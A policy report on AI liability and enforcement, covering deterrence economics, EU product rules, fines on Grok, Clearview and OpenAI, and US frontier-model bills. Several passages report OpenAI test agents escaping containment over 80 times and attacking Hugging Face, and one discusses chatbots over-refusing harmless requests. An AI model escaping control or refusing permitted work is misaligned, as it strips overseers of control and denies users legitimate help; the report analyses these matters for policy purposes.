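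Even a commercial developer is less exposed to liability once people have downloaded its model. A manufacturer isn't normally liable for a defect that arose after the product went on the market, unless the defect comes from software still under its control. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers clearly keeps that control, but a developer could argue that it has none over a downloaded copy. Anyone who substantially modifies the model and puts it back on the market becomes liable as its manufacturer.

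The rules apply only to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, so they don't cover any of the cases above. A substantial update to an older system counts as a new product, which should bring frequently updated chatbots under the rules fairly soon.

Some countries will miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before it, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 countries had draft laws and five had made no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, but Januschewsky reports that Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. A victim generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so until a country passes its own law, its courts can only interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible.

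### The directive the EU withdrew

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help victims who fall outside the product rules and claim that someone was at fault. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's breach of duty had caused an AI system's harmful output. Victims would still have had to prove the breach, so the proposal was weaker than strict liability.

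The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability rules in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. In a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela instead blamed "a big reluctance by the Council", where national governments vote. Both accounts can be true, since the governments' reluctance made the proposal easy to drop.

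Síkela also argued that the AI Act and the new product rules already cover parts of the problem. But in an interview published a few days earlier, Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, had argued that fines can punish a company without compensating anyone (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He is right about the fines, and the product rules fill only part of the gap. If Grok altered a woman's picture but she didn't become ill, she would have to rely on data-protection law or on her own country's rules about fault.

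Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want the Commission to try again, while the centre-right says Europe has enough regulation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new law to cover the testing and development of AI as well. The product rules may not cover these stages, because a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. OpenAI could try that defence if one of its test agents escaped again and damaged someone's property in the EU.

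## Has enforcement deterred misuse?

Nobody appears to have shown that enforcement has reduced AI misuse overall. Enforcement has changed some products, most quickly after authorities blocked a service or went to court. Fines have a weaker record. Courts have annulled some of Europe's best-known fines on technology companies, and companies are contesting or ignoring others.

### The price of a risky feature

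A penalty should deter a company if its expected cost is higher than what the company gains from the conduct. The economist Gary Becker set out this reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). With a discount for delay, the condition is:

p × F ÷ (1 + r)^t > G

Here G is the gain, p is the probability that the company has to pay, F is the penalty, t is the number of years before it pays, and r is the annual rate at which it discounts future money.

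In this example with invented figures, a company has built a feature for editing photos of real people. Launching it now, without good filters, would earn $20 million more than waiting until the filters are ready. The company expects a $100 million penalty if an authority wins a case against it, and it discounts future money by 10% a year.

| Chance of paying | Delay | Expected cost today | Does it deter? |
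|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 year | $27.3 million | Yes |
| 30% | 3 years | $22.5 million | Yes, just |
| 30% | 5 years | $18.6 million | No |
| 15% | 1 year | $13.6 million | No |
| 60% | 5 years | $37.3 million | Yes |

Halving the chance of paying halves the expected cost, while two more years of delay reduce it by only about 17%. But delay probably matters more than this suggests. A start-up that might run out of money could discount future costs by 30% a year, which would cut the three-year figure to $13.7 million. Delay also lowers the chance of paying, because a long case gives a company time to appeal, move its assets or wait for a friendlier government.

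The size of the penalty matters only up to what the company can pay. If this company had just $10 million, a 30% chance of losing everything in three years would have an expected cost of about $2.3 million, even if the law allowed a larger penalty.

The formula leaves out legal fees, bad publicity and lost customers, which may cost more than the penalty. It also fits daily penalties badly. Under the Dutch court's order on Grok, delay costs each company €100,000 a day instead of saving it money, at least until the penalties reach their cap. But the order does nothing about images Grok made before the ruling.

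### Users, nudify sites and large providers

Individual users can face severe penalties, but the chance of facing them can be small. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of research on crime found much better evidence that people respond to the certainty of being caught than to longer sentences. AI companies can make users more likely to be caught. *Grok stories* (Masnick and Bode, 2026) reports that police have arrested a number of people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X reported them. Someone who runs an open model at home and shares nothing is much less likely to be caught.

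A firm whose business depends on misuse loses more by obeying the law than a firm that can operate legally. Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 in September for having no age checks, and another £30,000 for failing to answer a request for information. The site introduced the checks and could go on serving adults. A nudify site that stops making nude images of people has no product, so it may treat a fine as a business expense or ignore it. To stop such a site, an authority probably has to cut off its customers or suppliers, or act against the people who run it.

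Large general-purpose providers should be the easiest to deter because they have assets, they earn most of their money from lawful uses, and better safeguards cost little compared with the rest of the business. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. Hiring many more people would have cost xAI a tiny fraction of the legal risk it later disclosed to investors.

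xAI may have thought a penalty unlikely. Or it may have seen weak safeguards as a selling point, which would make G much larger than the cost of a few salaries. Vergnolle leans towards the second explanation, arguing that the safeguards were missing for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

### How long it takes

Lingo settled seven months after the Biden robocall. But more than 11 months after Grok began editing photos of people on X to make them appear undressed, neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had announced a decision.

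| Case | Starting point | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, Dutch court | Image editing on X, late December 2025 | Injunction, March 2026 | 3 months |
| Grok, Canada's privacy commissioner | The same | Finding that the law was broken, June 2026 | Over 5 months |
| Lingo | Robocall, January 2024 | $1 million settlement, August 2024 | 7 months |
| Grok, Virginia and Oregon | Image editing on X, late December 2025 | Lawsuits filed, November 2026 | Almost 11 months |
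| Grok, Ofcom and the European Commission | The same | No decision by early December 2026 | Over 11 months so far |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Data breach, March 2023 | €15 million fine, November 2024; later annulled | 19 months |
| X, Digital Services Act | Investigation opened, December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | 2 years |
| Replika, Italy | Block on the service, February 2023 | €5 million fine, April 2025 | 26 months |

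The times are measured from different starting points, so small differences mean little. The outcomes aren't equivalent either, since a lawsuit only starts a case. Karadeglija (2026), in *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, reports a finding against the company, which is different from a fine, and a warning that its changes didn't go far enough.

Lingo's case was also unusually simple, because it concerned one carrier and one batch of calls, and Lingo agreed to settle. The Commission's earlier case against X took two years, so 11 months isn't slow by comparison. If the Grok investigation takes as long, the decision will come in January 2028.

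Some data-protection cases have taken even longer. In September 2026 Ireland's regulator fined Google more than €400 million over complaints dating back as far as 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). That case did not involve AI misuse, but the same regulator is now investigating Grok. A product manager deciding whether to launch a feature may leave the company long before such a case ends.

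### Clearview and the limits of a fine

Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of them, mainly to the police. Regulators object to the company's own conduct, not to misuse by its customers, but the case is still a good test of what happens when a foreign company refuses to cooperate.

France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined Clearview nearly €100 million in total, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The Dutch fine was €30.5 million. Digital Watch's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria over GDPR violations* reports that the company has refused to pay or comply "except in limited cases", arguing that it has no base in Europe.

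Britain's Information Commissioner's Office proposed fining Clearview AI about £17 million in 2021 and imposed a fine of just over £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction. A higher tribunal partly reversed that ruling in October 2025, and Clearview appealed. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the hearing that began on 19 October 2026. The judges must decide how far British law applies to a private company abroad that works for foreign police forces. They do not appear to have ruled by early December.

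Clearview had collected more than 20 billion images when Britain fined it. By October 2025 it claimed more than 60 billion. The fines didn't stop the collection, though the database might have grown even faster without them. In terms of the formula, European regulators raised F while p stayed close to zero.

Regulators and privacy campaigners have therefore looked for other targets. According to AFP's *Facial recognition firm Clearview fined €30.5 million* (2024), the Dutch regulator threatened "hefty fines" for companies that work with Clearview. The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. A possible prison sentence is harder for a manager to ignore than a fine is for a company, especially if the manager wants to travel to Europe.

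### Two Italian fines

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data and no system for checking users' ages. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled all of it a year later.

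The court annulled the decision on jurisdictional grounds. Under the GDPR, a company with its main European establishment in one country generally deals with that country's regulator in cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its main European establishment in February 2024, nearly nine months before the Garante issued its decision. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the court held that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland upon that recognition. The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections and didn't decide whether the company had broken the law.

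Cross-Border Data Forum's early commentary, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), described the ruling as overturning the substance of the Garante's decision. The court's reasons, published later, don't support that reading. Ireland could still pursue the same allegations. But *Establish, Then Escape?*, a later analysis of the full judgment, finds the court's reasoning unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap for the period when companies first launched generative AI.

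That gap matters for deterrence because a company can launch before it has a European office, open one during an investigation and have the case moved to another regulator. The new regulator can still punish the company, but the company has gained time.

The Garante fined Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. Reuters' *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025) reports that Replika had no legal basis for using people's data and no age checks to keep children out. The Garante noted in its announcement that a court challenge was pending. No result appears to have been published.

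### The fine that Washington wants annulled

The €120 million fine on X under the Digital Services Act concerned the platform's design and transparency, including blue checkmarks that the Commission considered deceptive, not Grok. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X. The department accused the Commission of trying to extend its authority to American companies outside its jurisdiction, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). The Commission replied that it had plenty of evidence and would defend its decision in court.

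The Justice Department can't cancel the fine, and its legal argument may fail. But a regulator considering a penalty for Grok now has to expect a dispute with the US government, and xAI can expect help with an appeal. Both could lower the chance that the company ever pays.

X has meanwhile proposed fixes, which the Commission accepted on 15 July 2026, as Lecourrier.vn's *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports. The Commission gave X about six months to carry them out, according to Novinky.cz's *Brusel přitvrzuje vůči síti X* (2026). This is fairly good evidence that the decision influenced X, even if X contests the fine, because the measures address the specific breaches the Commission had found.

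Like X, other companies have delayed paying their fines. Ireland's data-protection regulator has fined companies about €4.5 billion and received barely €20 million, less than 0.5%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm each fine before the company has to pay, so much of the rest may still be paid, though some won't be. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon, although it largely agreed that the company had broken the rules.

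### What made companies change?

OpenAI gave Italian users a privacy notice, a way to keep their data out of training and an age check within weeks of Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023. Italy's €15 million fine came more than a year later, so it can't have caused those changes. By making them, OpenAI could restore its service in a large market, which was probably a much stronger incentive than the distant prospect of a fine.

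Regulators have also got results without fining companies, by going to court or negotiating. In August 2024 Ireland's regulator asked the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop within about a month. Two months earlier, Meta had paused similar plans at the regulator's request. Meta resumed almost a year later, with clearer notices and an easier way to object.

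The Irish cases are persuasive because the changes applied to European users, whom the regulator was trying to protect. If a general policy change or worldwide bad press had been the main cause, X and Meta would have had less reason to limit the changes to Europe.

Grok's changes in January 2026 are much harder to explain. xAI says it strengthened its filters around 4 January, a day before Ofcom contacted X, so public outrage alone may have prompted that change. By the time X announced tighter limits ten days later, it faced bad press, blocks in two countries and an Ofcom investigation. Any of these could have led to the limits, or X could have been planning them already.

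Press coverage and enforcement also tend to follow the same event. Within a few weeks of a scandal, reporters write about it, officials investigate and victims sue, so if the company changes its product, an observer could attribute the change to any of the three. The company may also time its announcement to look responsive. OpenAI and Character.AI both announced protections on the day a family sued, but they must have started designing them earlier.

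Commercial partners are sometimes a more immediate threat than regulators. In May 2025 Civitai, a site where people share AI image models, banned models and images depicting real people. It cited demands from payment companies as well as new laws, including the Take It Down Act. The law may have influenced Civitai partly through the payment companies, which had their own reasons to avoid legal trouble. That influence would be hard to see in a count of fines, since nobody fined Civitai.

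The best evidence would come from a company's own records. Emails showing why and when managers approved a safeguard would be stronger evidence than any timeline. The pending lawsuits against OpenAI and xAI may produce such records.

### What researchers have measured

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether enforcement reduces AI misuse. The closest evidence comes from "booters", websites that knock other sites offline for a fee. Like nudify sites, they are cheap, easy to copy and often run by people abroad.

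In 2025 Anh Vu and colleagues published a study of an international operation against booters that began in December 2022. They combined data on web traffic, records of millions of attacks and conversations on underground forums. Over half of the sites that police seized in the first wave returned, typically within a day, but those that returned under new names lost 80% to 90% of their visitors. The first wave reduced attacks worldwide by 20% to 40% for at most six weeks, and the second wave had little effect.

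An earlier study of booters, by Ben Collier and colleagues in 2019, found that well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. But a coordinated FBI operation that combined takedowns with arrests cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

These results suggest that counting reappearing sites would understate the damage a takedown does, because customers may not follow.

They also suggest that authorities should act against many sites at once and expect to repeat the operation. The comparison is limited because a booter's customer knows that attacking a website is a crime, while a teenager using a nudify app may not know that they are breaking the law.

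AI misuse is harder to study partly because the data are poor. The FBI first counted AI-related scams separately for 2025, so there is no earlier figure to compare with. Databases of AI incidents rely heavily on news reports, and lawsuits generate news, so successful enforcement could increase the number of recorded incidents.

The EU's ban on nudify tools offers a better opportunity to measure deterrence. Researchers could compare visits to the same sites from inside and outside the EU, before and after 2 December 2026. If European visits fell while the others held steady, the ban would be a likely cause. Researchers would have to allow for Europeans who seem to be in another country because they use a VPN.

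### When the law deters too much

A company can also be too cautious, because it pays for the harm its product does but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a feature earns its provider $2 million a year, is worth $30 million to its users and causes $1 million of harm. If unclear law raises the provider's expected liability to $3 million, it will withdraw the feature, and users will lose $30 million in value to prevent $1 million of harm.

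In 2018, Craigslist similarly closed its entire personals section within days of Congress narrowing Section 230 for sites that facilitate prostitution or sex trafficking. It said it couldn't take the risk without jeopardising its other services. The closure also shut out people looking for a date, most of whom had done nothing wrong.

Blocks also disrupt lawful users' work. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe when Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023. They first studied more than 8,000 users of the coding site GitHub and found that Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to evade the block. In a later version with over 36,000 users, the results were mixed. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse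 on routine tasks. The block seems to have caused only a short disruption, which is a small drawback if it also produced the privacy changes.

The harm to Replika's users was more personal. Luka removed erotic role-play from the app in February 2023, the month Italy blocked it, and some adult users described losing a partner. Luka restored the feature for existing customers in March. The timing doesn't prove that Italy caused the removal, and a regulator worried about children had no obvious reason to want adults in other countries to lose the feature.

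In chatbots, this problem takes the form of refusing harmless requests. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues gave several models 250 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. GPT-4 refused far fewer, so a model could be reasonably safe without refusing so many. The test is now old, and it can't show whether fear of lawsuits contributed to the refusals.

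Some users object to tighter limits. Novak (2026) obtained complaints about Grok sent to the FTC, including the one quoted in the title of *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*. Such complaints can't show how much lawful material a filter blocks. To find out, a provider would have to publish a sample of refused requests and let outsiders judge how many it should have allowed, much as testers now publish the harmful requests that got through.

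## What do the cases imply for laws on frontier models?

Lawsuits and fines can make a large AI company pay for faked images or a break-in. They deter much less when the damage could cost more than everything the company owns. That is a good reason to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, before they cause harm.

The cases also suggest that rules should apply before public release, because OpenAI lost control of its agents during tests. A rule that requires only documents may achieve little, since Lingo and X both had paperwork stating that their controls were adequate.

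The EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but nobody appears to have paid a penalty under any of them. The US Congress is considering several stronger bills.

### What carries over from smaller harms

Nudify apps and scam calls hurt many people, one at a time, so courts and regulators see the same problem repeatedly and can learn from their mistakes. An engineered epidemic or an attack on a power grid might happen only once. It might harm too many people to compensate, and investigators might never find out which model the attacker used.

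Takedowns are therefore poorly suited to the largest harms, but prompt reporting matters even more. OpenAI's 83-day delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach seems to have done little damage, but the same delay could be disastrous if an agent left malicious code in a hospital's systems.

A law that quickly exposes small failures might also prevent some disasters, because large accidents often have the same causes as earlier small ones. OpenAI had warning signs in both the Tumbler Ridge case, where its staff had banned the shooter's first account, and in testing, where the company says it lost control of agents more than 80 times.

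### Damage that no company could pay for

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay what a court orders. The economist Steven Shavell analysed how this affects safety in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company can't lose more than it has, so it has too little reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI company has $10 billion in assets, and that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone uses its model to cause $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, so a safeguard that would remove the risk for $100 million a year is worth buying.

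But the company can lose only its $10 billion, so its expected liability is $10 million a year, and it saves $90 million a year by leaving the safeguard out. If it instead caused 1,000 injuries a year costing $1 million each, the expected damage would again be $1 billion a year. The company could pay for those injuries, so liability would give it a strong reason to buy the safeguard.

Managers also care about their reputations and other people's lives, which the calculation doesn't include. Some developers are worth far more than $10 billion, but much of that value would disappear after a disaster and so couldn't compensate anyone.

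In an earlier article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that regulation works better when companies can't pay for the harm or are likely to escape a lawsuit, and that liability works better when companies know more about the risks than regulators do. Frontier AI fits both cases, which is why most serious proposals combine regulation and liability.

### Making developers pay

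The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model state law that would make frontier developers strictly liable. Victims could sue individually or as a class without proving carelessness, and the state's attorney general could seek civil penalties. The law would also void contracts that require others to reimburse the developer, so a developer couldn't pass the cost on to a small companion app.

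In the Hugging Face case, strict liability would avoid the argument about whether OpenAI ignored or missed the warning signs. It would help the Tumbler Ridge families less, because they would still have to prove that ChatGPT contributed to the attack. It also wouldn't solve Shavell's problem, because the company in the example would still lose at most $10 billion.

A second model law from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. In any state that adopted it, the law would settle a question that the ChatGPT suicide cases have left open.

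Gabriel Weil proposes a more direct answer to the judgment-proof problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would allow punitive damages for near misses, meaning small accidents that could easily have been much worse. The company would then pay for the risk it took as well as the harm it did.

In the example, the company avoids paying for $990 million of expected damage a year, the difference between $1 billion of expected damage and $10 million of expected liability. Suppose the same carelessness also has a 50% chance each year of causing a small accident that costs someone $5 million. A court would need to add $990 million ÷ 0.5, or $1.98 billion, to the damages for each small accident.

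That is nearly 400 times the actual loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. Ten years earlier, it had upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. The earlier decision gives Weil's proposal some legal support, but a developer would certainly appeal.

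The sum also depends on the chance of disaster, which nobody knows. If it were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the extra damages would fall to about $20 million. Of the cases so far, the Hugging Face attack is the best candidate for such an award, and a jury would have to estimate how close it came to something far worse. A company could also hide its near misses to avoid paying billions, so the proposal would need heavy penalties for concealment.

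Compulsory insurance would make more money available for compensation than the company has. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, US nuclear operators must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If the damage from an accident exceeds that amount, all operators pay into a shared fund. The insurance and the fund total about $16 billion, which is also the limit of the operators' liability.

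Shavell found that insurance makes companies more careful only if the insurer can see what precautions they take and adjust the premium to match. An insurer that knew about OpenAI's 80 incidents would presumably have demanded a better-isolated test network. But insurers have no record of AI disasters to base premiums on, and some already exclude AI from ordinary policies. Compulsory cover would probably do more for someone hurt by an underfunded company's app than for the victims of a trillion-dollar disaster, which no insurer could pay for.

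### Safe harbours and approval before release

A safe harbour protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets a set standard. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed one in 2025 that would protect developers if they disclosed information about how they train their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The attraction is that companies know what they have to do, and careful ones need not fear a jury.

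A safe harbour would have to require evidence that a company's safeguards work, and it should end when the company learns that they don't. If paperwork were enough, Lingo's one-page form and X's risk reports might both have qualified.

Under one Illinois General Assembly bill, a developer with a suitable safety protocol would count as compliant if it accepted the EU's safety requirements or let a US federal agency evaluate its models. This would spare companies duplicate rules, but any weakness in the EU requirements or the federal evaluations would also weaken the Illinois law.

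OpenAI's own blueprint for federal law supports liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbour. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the blueprint states this only as a principle, so legislators would still have to write the standard.

Requiring approval before release would avoid the judgment-proof problem and the need to prove causation, because an official would act before anyone was hurt. But it would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, where the agents escaped before release. It might also not have covered Grok's edit button, which was added to an existing service, unless the law required new approval for major changes.

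A regulator also needs enough staff to keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that the government could run the tests itself, since there are only about five frontier labs. It suggests this might be faster and more independent than creating a private industry of assessors.

The US government already blocks some releases without such a law. ARI (2026), a policy group with its own blueprint, wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria. A statute could at least specify what companies have to prove and allow them to appeal.

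### Proof, innovation, open models and speech

After a disaster, victims may be unable to show which model helped the attacker, or whether a textbook would have helped as much. Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules on causation. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let a woman injured by a drug her mother had taken sue several manufacturers, because she couldn't identify the one that made the pills. Each manufacturer's liability would depend on its market share. This would be a rough solution for AI, since the developer with the best safeguards might also have the most customers and so owe the most. Safety rules avoid the problem of proving causation, because a regulator can punish a developer for a missing safeguard without linking it to an injury.

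Critics also warn that heavy liability would slow useful work and favour the largest companies. Legislators can exempt small developers, and most current laws and bills do so in some form. Such exemptions don't answer the concern about slowing useful work, but rules limited to a few severe dangers should slow it less than general liability for anything a customer does.

Open models are a harder problem because the developer has no control over the copies. A developer that had to pay for every crime later committed with its models would probably stop publishing them, and outside researchers and small companies would lose models they can inspect and adapt.

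A 2025 bill to create a testing programme at the US Department of Energy would treat open publication like any other release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer that published without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Checking before release makes particular sense for open models because the developer can't recall them afterwards, as the Stable Diffusion case in Wisconsin showed. It seems fairest to judge the developer on what it controlled when it released the model, such as its training data and its tests of how easily others could remove the safeguards.

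Developers may also object that requiring safety reports compels them to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X against parts of a California law that made social networks report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. A report that an agent escaped from a test is much more factual, so a state should find it easier to defend requiring one.

The AI LEAD Act, a proposed federal product liability law, describes itself as setting rules "without implicating expressive speech", according to the copy on congress.wiki. Congress can't settle that constitutional question by saying so in a statute, but the distinction is useful because liability for what a chatbot said about the Stoics might restrict speech, while a duty to isolate a test network does not.

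### The laws already passed

| Law | Main duties | Highest penalty | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | No announced penalty |
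| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, with faster reporting of incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU's law is the only one of the three that clearly goes beyond plans, reports and disclosure. A company whose model poses "systemic risk" must look for and reduce dangers that could spread widely, including ones created by customers. If criminals used such a model for hacking, the European Commission could fine the developer for inadequate safeguards, but not merely because the crime happened. The Act gives the victims no compensation.

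The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Its planned investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic would be the first real test of these powers.

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must explain how they manage catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, while the RAISE Act allows 72 hours for reporting.

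These thresholds exclude nearly everything that has led to a lawsuit so far. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people, and each chatbot suicide case involves one death. Even the Hugging Face attack may not have been reportable. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws generally require actual harm, such as death or injury, before an event counts as a critical safety incident. The laws make an exception for a model that deceives its developer to escape control, which might cover some escaped agents.

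California chose disclosure partly because an attempt at stricter rules had failed. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers that failed to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a wider consensus around published safety frameworks.

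A published plan is useful because a developer breaks SB 53 if it doesn't follow its own framework. The attorney general can compare the company's conduct with its written promise, and the FTC found that kind of case easy to prove against DoNotPay. But a company can weaken this check by promising less. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI denied this, and no penalty appears to have followed.

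### What Congress is considering

Three bills led the debate in early December: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

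The proposals differ most in who does the testing and what a company must achieve. FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. MONITOR would require approval before release, but FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards.

Other proposals focus on liability. The senators who want civil and criminal liability for AI misuse argue that it would give companies more reason to stop attacks by rogue agents (Law360). Trahan has also drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

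Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill then before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face attack shows the differences well:

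| Proposal | What it might have changed at Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Senators' push for liability | Prosecutors might have had a charge against OpenAI, but only if the final text did not require intent |
| CLAIM Act | Hugging Face would have had an easier claim for compensation |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | An outside evaluator might have noticed the flaws in OpenAI's testing, but OpenAI would have had no binding federal standard to meet |
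| MONITOR Act | Probably little, because the agents escaped before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators might have examined the models first, and OpenAI would have been liable to Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's draft | Probably nothing, since theft of a test's answers is hard to call an imminent catastrophe |

The SAFE AI Act would have changed the most because it covers internal deployment as well as release, although OpenAI could argue that a test is not a deployment. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That wording fits an escaped agent much better than a customer deliberately using a model to hack, so it might not help the 17 organisations attacked by the extortionist who used Claude.

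In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add model containment rules to the FRONTIER Act because of the attack, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

Under the original July version of FRONTIER, companies that broke its rules on emergency orders could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes, according to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan (2026). As with the Dutch order on Grok, the penalties would grow the longer a company delayed.

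None of these proposals is close to becoming law. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to start again. If the SAFE AI Act passed, most of it wouldn't apply for another 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately.

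In the meantime, the White House is using less formal pressure. AI executives signed an accord on frontier safety with President Trump in September, and a White House body called the SI Force has told developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

### Can Washington override the states?

A federal law can displace state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. Companies want one set of rules, but many safety advocates fear that Congress would replace the states' laws with something weaker.

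Federal override of state frontier laws has been disputed repeatedly in 2026. The Great American AI Act, a draft published in June, could have overridden all three states' laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its broad override made it harmful on balance.

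The July version of FRONTIER was narrower. It would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk, but largely let states keep regulating how people deploy and use AI. Policy Gradients supported that compromise. A September Senate draft combined a duty of care for AI companies with another override of state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws, but after criticism the company said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

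By December, all three leading bills had dropped the idea of overriding stronger state laws. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act call it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The Trump administration has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The privacy group EPIC has opposed each of these moves and argues that no president or agency can erase a state's AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that a president can't repeal a state law by order, but an agency can sometimes displace one if Congress has given it that power.

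The effect of any override on the pending cases would depend heavily on its wording. An override limited to new duties about catastrophic risk would probably not affect Virginia's consumer-protection case against xAI. It is less clear whether it would affect California's case against OpenAI, because a judge who ordered OpenAI to change how it tests frontier models would in effect be imposing a safety rule.
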